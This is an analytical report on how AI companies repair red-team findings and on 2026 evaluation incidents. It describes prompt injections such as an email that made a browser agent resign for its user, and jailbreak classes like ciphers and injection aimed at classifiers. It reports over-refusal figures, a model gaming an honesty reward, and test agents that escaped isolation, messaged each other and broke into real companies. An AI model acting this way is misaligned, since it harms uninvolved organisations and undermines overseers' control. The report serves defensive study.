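A company can respond to a finding in several ways. The speeds below are rough estimates and exclude time spent agreeing on who should do the work.

| Repair | Usual owner | Time to ship | New fault it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The developer's training team | Weeks or months | The model refuses harmless requests or learns a new bad habit |
| Add or adjust a filter | Safeguards or platform security team | Days or weeks | The filter blocks legitimate work |
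| Change the product's code or settings | Product team | Hours for a setting, months for a redesign | A feature stops working or a new flaw appears |
| Reduce permissions | Product team or the customer's administrator | Minutes, if the controls exist | The assistant cannot do its job, or users approve requests without reading them |
| Ban or restrict accounts | Trust and safety team | Minutes after detection | Innocent users lose access |

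Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 jailbreak shows how a filter can make a model safer but less useful. After the US government learned of the technique from an outside report, Anthropic trained a new filter in less than three weeks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) claims that the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its filters to stop many requests that were probably innocent, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past a cautious filter is less likely to reach anything dangerous. The company sends blocked requests to an older, less capable model, so the user still gets some help.

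In December 2025, OpenAI announced that its automated red team had found a new class of prompt injection against the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and that the company had retrained the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it. In one demonstration, described by TechInformed, the automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. After the update, the system flagged the attempt.

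Retraining can also teach a model something nobody intended. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a version of Claude Mythos Preview in training was overloading its answers with caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports the episode as a success for early detection, which seems fair, although losing three days of training on a large model is expensive.

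Permissions can limit the damage from an attack even when nobody recognises it. Microsoft's assistant Copilot Cowork, for example, must ask the user before taking a sensitive action. A product team can add such a step without waiting for the model's developer to solve prompt injection. But the step makes the team's product worse to make up for a weakness in someone else's component, so the team may prefer to wait.

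### Retesting and passing on the lesson

After repairing an ordinary flaw, an engineer can usually check the repair by repeating the original attack. With a language model, one failed attack is weak evidence that the repair worked. If a jailbreak still works 1% of the time after a repair, a tester who tries it 50 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it work.

If a tester makes n independent attempts and none succeeds, the highest success rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

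1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a tester makes n attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is approximately 3/n. After 50 failed attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%. The tester needs 299 attempts without a success to show that the rate is below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Measuring an improvement is difficult too. Suppose a repair halves an attack's success rate from 10% to 5%, and the tester tries the attack 50 times on each version. In about 22% of such comparisons, the repaired version will look no better than the old one, and the company might discard a useful repair.

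These figures apply only to the exact prompt in the test. An attacker can reword it, and the repair may work much less well on variations, so the tester needs to try those too. Anthropic's figure of over 99% likewise refers to one technique. OpenAI did not guarantee that its Atlas repair would stop prompt injection in general, and Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Someone has to decide what failure rate is low enough, preferably before the retest, when nobody yet knows which threshold would allow the product to ship.

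A later change to the model can also bring an old failure back. Microsoft has released a tool called RAMPART that turns red-team findings into tests that engineers can repeat, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The findings are then still available after the people who made them have moved on to another product. Google's red team records its findings as "attack narratives", accounts of what it did and how well the defences held, and shares them with the teams involved. A company probably needs both, because a team can learn the reasoning behind an attack from a narrative and use a repeatable test to catch the same mistake automatically.

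### Repeated rounds on the Phi-3 models

Microsoft published an unusually complete account of this process in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). Phi-3 is a family of language models, the smallest of which can run on a phone. Each round of the break-fix cycle had five stages:

1. The training team collected examples of how the model should respond to risky requests.
2. It trained the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary ones to preserve the quality of its other answers.
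3. It ran automated tests and chose the most promising versions.
4. The red team attacked those versions.
5. The results of the tests and attacks determined which weaknesses the next round of training should address.

The red team played an unskilled user who just asked for harmful material, and a user who knew some published jailbreaks and simple ways of encoding text. It tested both approaches in single prompts and longer conversations, using GPT-4 to simulate the unskilled user in the longer ones. The team checked the automated scores by hand and ran the same attacks on rival models from Google, Mistral and Meta for comparison.

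After several rounds of safety training, the share of harmful answers to the red team's prompts was 75% lower on average than before any safety training. This figure does not show how much the later rounds added to the first. The training team had also written new examples in response to the red team's findings, so the models may have done better on these prompts than they would on unfamiliar attacks.

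The repairs made the models less useful. On a public test of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, the medium-sized Phi-3 model refused 79% of the harmful prompts but also 12.4% of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more of the harmful prompts, 81.5%, and only 2.4% of the harmless ones. Some excessive refusal may be unavoidable, but Llama 3's result suggests that Microsoft could have greatly reduced it without weakening protection.

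According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft reused the training examples from the smallest model for the larger ones, with some additions. This spreads a fix through a family of products with little extra work, but it may spread the gaps as well. Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model trained on the same examples, usually resisted direct requests and well-known jailbreaks, but role-playing over several messages could still make it produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech. The red team got these results in all four languages it tested.

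### Separate teams or joint ones

The Phi-3 red team worked independently of the people who trained the models. It took its categories of harm from Microsoft's company-wide standard, and these did not always match the categories in the training data, so it might find harms that the training team had overlooked. A separate team also has less to lose from a delayed launch and is less likely to accept a weak fix just because a colleague worked hard on it.

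Separating red teams from product teams slows the work and sometimes limits what each team understands. A product team that receives one successful prompt may block that prompt without fixing the underlying problem. Westerhoff wants product teams to fix the pattern behind a finding as well as the example, which is easier if the people who found it can explain what else they tried. The red team may not know which fixes are possible. Working side by side, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call purple teaming, addresses both problems.

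OpenAI has automated much of this joint work. It trains an AI attacker to find prompt injections by rewarding it for those that succeed. According to ITPro, the company then continually trains new versions of its browser agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still work. This should be much faster than sending a report to another department. But if OpenAI used the same attacker to judge the result, it could wrongly conclude that an agent that resists this attacker resists attacks in general. Human testers or a different automated attacker would give a better check.

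The best arrangement is probably to keep the teams separate when they choose targets and confirm repairs, and to let them work together in between. Google does some of this by having its teams compare notes after an exercise. But none of the companies reports comparing separate and joint work on the same product, so the case for either rests mainly on experience and common sense.

### Staff, release decisions and unfinished repairs

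Dividing the work well does not help if the teams have no time to fix problems. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and transferred some researchers from training to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The public did not learn of these changes until 31 August.

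Anthropic had a similar backlog in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Automated monitors flagged environments where the model could cheat, and a person then had to decide whether each warning was correct. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and problems were accumulating faster than it could fix them. In April, it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month. During that time, it withdrew over 10% of those in use, returning each one only after fixing it.

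Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. Its response includes stricter criteria for dismissing warnings and closer work with the environments' owners. At the end of August, some high-risk environments were still out of use, awaiting manual review.

Moving staff before a launch may prevent some of this backlog. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the model's safeguards by reassigning staff from other teams. Microsoft relies more on regular reviews. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it carried out more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, such as systems that affect a person's access to healthcare. That total doesn't show how many launches the reviews delayed or how many known flaws remained when products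 shipped, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the reviews are more than a formality.

Anthropic's spring effort also had a gap, because the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but for most only checked a sample of the records afterwards. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. An outside testing partner's environment had been connected to the internet by mistake.

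## Suppliers, testing contractors and customers

The test environment in those three incidents belonged to Irregular, a security firm that the largest AI developers hire to measure how well their new models can hack. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines, which Irregular ran, were connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which neither noticed for about three months. When one company hires another to do security work, each can easily assume that the other has checked.

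### An agent bought through a cloud platform

Cloud companies publish terms that divide security work between themselves and their customers. Under Amazon's terms, Amazon secures the buildings, machines and basic software, while the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. Microsoft's version for AI has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application around it, and the way people use it. Microsoft does more of the work when it runs more of the product, but the customer always decides who may see its data.

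Suppose a small accounting firm wants an agent to sort invoices. It picks one built on Anthropic's Claude, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer through their clouds, and connects it to its folder of client files. The connector, a small program that lets the agent search and open those files, comes from another company. A scammer then sends the firm an invoice containing hidden instructions for the agent to email him other clients' records.

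The cloud company has to keep intruders out of the firm's account, but that wouldn't stop this leak, because nobody has broken in and the agent opens only files it has permission to open. Anthropic can make Claude less likely to follow the instructions in the invoice, but it doesn't know which files the firm considers private. The connector's maker decides what the connector can do, and a connector that can only read files is much safer than one that can also send them. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its own directory for safety and security, but a customer can install one from elsewhere.

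The accounting firm can limit the agent to one client's folder at a time, or require a person to approve every outgoing message. These are probably the most reliable protections in the example, but they depend on the party with the least expertise. The agent's seller could make narrow permissions the default, so that a customer who never changes the settings is still fairly safe.

The same model can come with different safeguards depending on where a customer buys it. Anthropic checks uploads on its own services against known images of child sexual abuse and reports any matches, but leaves its third-party partners to run their own screening. A customer who buys Claude through a cloud company should ask what that company monitors and who would act on a warning.

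Developers also set terms for their suppliers. Anthropic's suppliers must follow a code of conduct and apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. Those that handle Anthropic's data or infrastructure must also document their security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. A testing firm could meet all these requirements and still connect a dangerous test to the internet by mistake.

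When a flaw lies in a supplier's component, the developer has to report it as well as protect itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a tool for managing software packages, which OpenAI ran on its own computers. OpenAI rebuilt its copy, tightened access to it, and reported the flaws to the maker, JFrog, because JFrog's other customers were presumably exposed too.

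### Testing firms and non-profit evaluators

Irregular builds simulated company networks and gives a model a goal, such as helping a dishonest employee get into a database. It runs each test thousands of times and usually compares the new model with an older one. Developers use outside firms partly because they can't build enough varied environments themselves and partly because they want an assessment from someone who did not train the model. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to check the set-up or read the results closely.

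The testers generally get a model with reduced cyber safeguards, because filters would hide what it can do. They send requests to the model on Anthropic's servers instead of receiving a copy, and where possible the company stores none of the content. Keeping the model on Anthropic's servers protects it from theft but doesn't stop it from attacking someone else from the tester's machines.

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, and that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Few companies train models like theirs, so losing even one of these clients would probably hurt Irregular's business. Irregular has a reason to do careful work, because its business depends on its reputation, but it also has a reason not to embarrass a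 client in public.

METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could do serious harm on their own, depends less on developers' fees. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. Outside funding solves only part of the problem, though, because METR still needs a developer's permission to see anything confidential, and a developer can stop inviting a reviewer it finds too harsh.

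Developers can give outside reviewers material that they withhold from the public. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, so it could assess reasoning that the public could not read. Anthropic revised the report during the process, and METR reviewed both versions. METR also promised to publish an updated review if the final public text changed in any way that affected its opinions, which helps prevent a developer from obtaining a favourable review and then editing the document.

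Such access makes the reviewer a target. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public AI models, and later probed its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer that shares secrets with five evaluators also depends on the security of all five, some of which are small organisations.

Reviews can also arrive too late to affect a decision. METR published its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 after the report but before either review. METR did test that model before its release, as it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. But METR has argued since January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before anyone releases it. In 2026, an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

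### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator working inside the company could see such a model much earlier. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had earlier spent three weeks doing similar work at Anthropic and published the results in March. Temporary placements therefore came before the September pledges, and METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report of a permanent placement at either company.

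The value of permanently placing an evaluator inside a company would depend on the terms. The evaluator would be little more independent than a member of staff if the company chose them, decided which projects they saw and approved what they published. An evaluator who could talk to the board, or publish a warning without permission, would be a stronger check. Even that evaluator might not be able to stop a dangerous test unless the company had agreed to that in advance.

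Embedded evaluators may also come to think like the people they work with. But an outside evaluator who visits for three weeks has to rely heavily on what the company chooses to show. The two kinds of review would probably work best together, because the insider can notice changes and the outsider can question what the insider has started to take for granted.

### Early access for defenders

Developers also give some customers early access to a model's hacking abilities, or access with fewer safeguards, so that these customers can fix their software before criminals have similar abilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners and then to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also lets individual security professionals apply for looser restrictions on some other models.

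The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. When OpenAI announced the model in September 2026, it said it would use its Daybreak programme to widen access and loosen those safeguards.

The case for giving defenders a head start is that, once attacks are cheap to develop, defenders have to find flaws before attackers do. That advantage may not last long, and an organisation that gets access a year late may have none. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it expects that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, will soon be about as capable as its own.

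The choice of customers therefore matters, and one objection is that developers choose firms they already know. A large bank has a security team that can apply for access and act on the results. A rural hospital may lack both the contacts and the staff, and criminals who find the bank too hard to attack can target the hospital instead.

The objection is weaker when the early customer makes software that others use. If the maintainers of a common component find and repair a flaw, a hospital that uses the component benefits as soon as it installs the update, whereas few others gain much when a bank uses the model only on its own systems. On this reasoning, developers should put maintainers of shared software first, including volunteers who cannot pay, and Anthropic's choice of the 40 additional organisations seems sensible.

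The wider benefit also depends on whether customers are allowed to share what they find. Anthropic at first restricted what its partners could share. After criticism, it allowed them to tell other firms' security teams, government agencies, software maintainers, journalists and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, was among those who had written to the company about the restrictions. Some secrecy is reasonable until a maintainer has fixed a flaw, but a rule that stops partners from warning each other removes much of the wider benefit.

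A pilot announced on 3 September 2026 is aimed at smaller defenders. The Center for Internet Security (2026), a non-profit that runs the information sharing centre for US state and local governments, will work with OpenAI to help public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure find flaws and decide which to repair first. It wants participants of different sizes and levels of expertise, and will publish guidance for others. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants or an end date. The promised help with repairs may matter most, because a town with one IT worker gains little from a list of 200 flaws if it can't repair them.

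Customers can lose this kind of access suddenly. In June 2026, Anthropic opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, then suspended its latest models in a dispute with the US government, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes. Dozens of prominent security leaders warned that the government might be weakening the country's defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). A defender who relies on one supplier's model probably needs another way to do the same work.

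Each new customer also adds risk. Partners with access to Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards, so a careless partner could cause the same kind of accident as a testing firm. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing safety practices for these partners.

### Tests that reached real companies

The incidents at Irregular came to light because OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, an accident in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic responded by searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 23 and 24 July it found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

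Irregular ran all the tests in the table.

| Developer | When it happened | How the developer found out | Who told the victims | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | It searched its own records on 23–24 July | Anthropic, starting on 27 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Meta | Unclear | Irregular says it told all affected developers in late July | Unclear | 5 August, from Meta |
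| Google | May 2026 | Irregular told it in late July | Google says it made sure they knew, but gives no date | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

In an Irregular test separate from the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular says it normally checks whether an invented company exists, but missed this one because the real site was obscure. One of Anthropic's incidents and one of Google's also began with a shared name.

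None of the victims had agreed to take part in a test, and the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude obtained passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, including one at a security company. The registry that hosted the package removed it automatically after about an hour, but Anthropic found out only when it read its own records in July.

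These runs were so rare that Anthropic's usual sample checks could easily miss them. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones, and even a 10% sample would more likely than not have missed all six. Irregular adds that the trouble typically started hundreds of steps into a run, and that ordinary security monitors are little help because a hacking test sets them off constantly. Checking that the machines had no internet connection would have been much less work than finding the bad runs afterwards.

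Irregular argues that the cases are not separate incidents because they come from one fault. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejects this in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* because a shared cause does not turn several break-ins into one. He adds that Irregular's report lacks dates for its improvements, the names of the people in charge of them and a way for outsiders to verify them. Both criticisms seem right, because a victim cares about what happened to its own systems and a developer choosing a testing firm needs evidence that the fault won't recur.

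The timing of the report shows how dependence on clients can affect disclosure. Irregular said it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers" out of respect for their processes. But when Irregular published the report in August, Google had not commented publicly, although Irregular had told it about the problem in late July. Irregular had declined to tell The Record whether any clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Confidentiality is normal in a testing contract, but here it left the public with an incomplete list of affected clients.

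Google defended its silence by saying that its safety measures had worked. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the company said Gemini had stopped by itself in all three break-ins and caused no harm. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google also told the authorities. By then the other affected developers already knew of the fault, so publicity would have helped them less than usual. But it might have led clients of other testing firms to check their own records, as Anthropic did after reading about OpenAI.

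Lawmakers did not accept that hiring a contractor relieved Meta of responsibility. Meta attributed its incident to a mistake by Irregular, but Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's letter to Mark Zuckerberg (Blunt Rochester's Senate office, 2026) asked about Meta's own containment and monitoring, and who at the company approves tests with reduced safeguards. It seems fair that Meta shares the blame. Irregular had to secure its machines, but Meta chose to put a capable model with weakened safeguards on them and could have insisted on proof that they were isolated.

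Anthropic has since moved closer to that position. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, before restarting them, asked every organisation that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Tests have no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- The tester first has the model look for weaknesses in the test environment, under close human supervision.
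- Someone confirms that the task can actually be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for an answer elsewhere.
- The prompt orders the model to stay within stated limits. Anthropic's old prompt had only told Claude, wrongly, that it had no internet access.
- A monitor watches the model as it works, and ends the run and alerts a person if it goes outside those limits.

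When a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester will decide together whether they can reliably stop a model that goes too far. Irregular thinks such tests are sometimes necessary, since real attackers use the internet and a sealed simulation may underestimate what a model could do for them. Irregular plans to document each test's assumptions with its customers, recheck invented names before every run and set up an internal team to challenge its own security. Google says it also worked with its testing partner on changes.

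Anthropic describes its practices as commitments and doesn't mention inspections or penalties. The practices will also take time, because the company wants testers to attack their own environments at length before they start testing. A firm that has to deliver results in 48 hours can't do that properly, so developers will have to allow more time before a launch or pay for the preparation in advance.

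### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI used no contractor for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It ran the test on its own systems, with reduced safeguards so that it could measure the full hacking ability of several models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some got out and, from 11 July 2026, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

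Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask it to cancel some stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. If Hugging Face had relied on OpenAI for a warning, the agents would have had another week in its systems.

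Hugging Face investigated the attack with openly available models that it ran itself. OpenAI admitted the company to its trusted access programme only afterwards (OpenAI, 2026). This is a good reason to give early access to companies that hold what an AI agent is likely to target, in this case test data. The incident also shows that a defender with weaker models can still stop an attack, although the agents had already obtained some private data.

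In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. When the security team dealt with a related outage on 5 July, its leaders did not know how significant those messages were, and the company restarted the tests after repairs. OpenAI's failure to get its staff's warning to the right people therefore contributed to a break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no way of knowing that the test was going on, so it could not ask OpenAI to stop it.

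OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not connected them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It now requires these monitors whenever its most capable models use tools in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

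The test also made trouble more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. This supports Anthropic's rule about checking that a task is possible, though such a check can be difficult when a test is meant to find out what a new model can do.

The agents also used four accounts that belonged to other people on four other online services. OpenAI said it would notify the companies that run such services, so the accounts' owners, who have no relationship with OpenAI, may depend on those companies to warn them.

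OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the 91-page review to events between 7 and 13 July. Those dates exclude the warning in May, the start of the response to the outage on 5 July and the alarm on 19 July.

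The limit was reasonable for a study of the agents, since most of their relevant actions took place that week. But it kept the independent review from judging how OpenAI had handled the warnings, which matters most to a company worried about being the next victim. The public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own report for that. The report is fairly candid, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on it for a critical account of what OpenAI had missed.

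Anthropic has discussed broader terms for a METR review of its own incidents, including access to every transcript and the models involved. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning the review, and METR's list of publications up to 5 November does not include the review.

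## Testing by government institutes

CAISI and UK AISI, like METR, depend on developers for access. Their agreements with companies are voluntary, so they need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. But governments fund both institutes, so unlike Irregular, they don't depend on developers for income. Neither institute loses a client by reporting bad news or earns more when a model sells well.

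Governments also know things that companies do not. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers bring expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). A company's red team may have to guess which part of a weapons project would stop an amateur, while a government may have classified evidence. UK AISI made a similar case for government testers in October 2024.

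Funding limits how much of this knowledge the institutes can use in tests. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Yet UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. UK AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

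### From agreement to retest

An engagement starts with an agreement. In August 2024, CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under which it would receive major new models before and after their release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, CAISI also planned to work closely with UK AISI on its suggestions for improvements. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out some leading developers.

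The developer then gives the testers access to its systems, often in versions that customers never use. The testers look for attacks and report them privately, the developer fixes the weaknesses, and the testers try again. The table lists the access described in Anthropic's account and in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The companies published both on the same day in September 2025.

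| Access | Who gave it | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only models | Both | See what the model can do without refusals, and judge how harmful an answer really is |
| Prototypes of safeguards | Both | Find flaws before launch |
| Design details and content policies | Both | Aim at likely weak points instead of searching blindly |
| Classifier scores | Anthropic | See how close a failed attempt came to getting past the filter |
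| The reasoning of monitoring models | OpenAI | See why the monitor flagged or missed a message |
| Suspended account bans | OpenAI | Fail as often as they need to |

Anthropic let the testers start with an unprotected model and work up to one with every safeguard in place, refining their attacks as they went. Access to the unprotected model also lets testers tell whether a protected model gave a useless answer about a dangerous subject because the safeguards worked or because the model doesn't know the subject.

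### Why a tester's success can overstate the risk

A criminal has almost none of these advantages. Knowing which layer of defence stopped an attack spares a tester most of the attempts they would otherwise need, and classifier scores give even more detailed feedback. OpenAI says UK AISI found some failures that malicious users without this access and expertise would find much harder to reach.

Suspending account bans probably makes the largest difference. If developing a universal jailbreak takes 200 attempts, and each carries a 5% chance of a ban, an attacker would lose ten accounts on average, while a tester with bans suspended would lose none. Towards the end of UK AISI's work with OpenAI, universal jailbreaks needed sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably allow it to detect and eventually ban someone developing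 one, but it doesn't publish the number of warnings or how quickly a ban would follow.

There are reasons not to discount the findings too far. Only the first attacker has to develop a jailbreak, and anyone he gives it to can use it with far fewer failures. An attacker may also have months to spend on a single model, while an institute has other models to test. To estimate the real risk, somebody would have to repeat a successful attack with an ordinary customer's access and count the attempts, hours and accounts it took, figures that neither company reports.

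### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two new flaws of the kind that occur in ordinary software. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

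CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It later found that an attacker could get past those protections by also hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. At that rate, an attacker who made four independent attempts without being stopped would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

The case is a good argument for putting software and AI specialists on the same team, as CAISI did. A software specialist alone might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, and an AI specialist alone might have hijacked the agent but been able to do little with it. The team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws.

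OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, whereas Microsoft took four months to fix EchoLeak. OpenAI doesn't describe the fix, but the speed suggests that it changed ordinary code or settings rather than retraining the model, which normally takes weeks. If so, the agent may have remained open to hijacking by other routes. In December 2025, OpenAI was still finding new prompt injections against the similar agent in its Atlas browser.

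OpenAI also reports no retest results, although a short retest would have been informative. If the fix had done nothing, an attack that works half the time would have only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row.

### UK AISI's rounds with OpenAI

UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI's biosecurity and red-teaming specialists looked for universal jailbreaks, and the two organizations met about once a week. OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration so that the testers could examine a recent finding more closely.

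UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers. Tests of the whole product seem to have been the most useful. They exposed configuration flaws that let harmful material enter or leave without moderation. A better classifier wouldn't have helped, because the material never reached it.

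OpenAI kept a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks and used it to improve and measure its monitoring. Reusing old findings this way is sensible, but the continued search for new jailbreaks was a better check. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of tests in three other campaigns and hired or worked with other outside testers, so the improvements can't all be credited to UK AISI.

### The redesign at Anthropic

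At Anthropic, CAISI and UK AISI both tested Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that the company uses to spot and block jailbreaks. They tried several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before release and afterwards. The flaws they found fall into a few classes:

- prompt injection aimed at the classifiers themselves
- harmful requests disguised with ciphers or other encodings
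- attempts to hide harmful material in both questions and answers, using methods designed around Anthropic's particular defences.

The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic credits these discoveries to government testers without saying which institute made each one.

One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's usual detection missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than patching its filters against that one disguise. That was probably the right decision, because an attacker who loses one disguise can try another. But a redesign takes more work than a patch and can introduce new faults. Anthropic doesn't report how long the redesign took or whether it blocked more harmless requests, so it is hard to judge when another company should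 do the same.

Anthropic learned that long engagements find more complex flaws than single tests do. During critical phases, it kept channels open for daily communication with the institutes. It sees public bug bounties as a complement to this testing, because they attract many different people and produce many reports, while a small expert team can spend longer on one difficult weakness.

### What the institutes confirm

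All of these details come from the companies. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short statement about the two accounts, confirms that both companies gave UK AISI the in-depth access it needed, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The statement does not include the findings. OpenAI's post is also the public source for UK AISI's opinion that OpenAI's safeguards became much stronger.

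The accounts are good evidence that the flaws existed, since a company gains little by inventing weaknesses in its own products. They are weaker evidence of how well the repairs worked, because neither company gives a success rate before and after the repairs or the number of reports still open when a model went on sale. An institute could publish both figures without helping an attacker.

### The American testing order

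The voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) begins with a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. Officials must set a threshold on this benchmark, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The agencies building the process must also consult the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

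A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of early access, and the two can jointly choose which "trusted partners" get the model next. The partners are meant to use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Thirty days is at least ten times as long as Irregular usually gets for a test, but much shorter than UK AISI's work with OpenAI, which lasted more than three months. It may be long enough to measure whether a model can hack, though several rounds of attack and repair would be hard to fit in. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so the scheme would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

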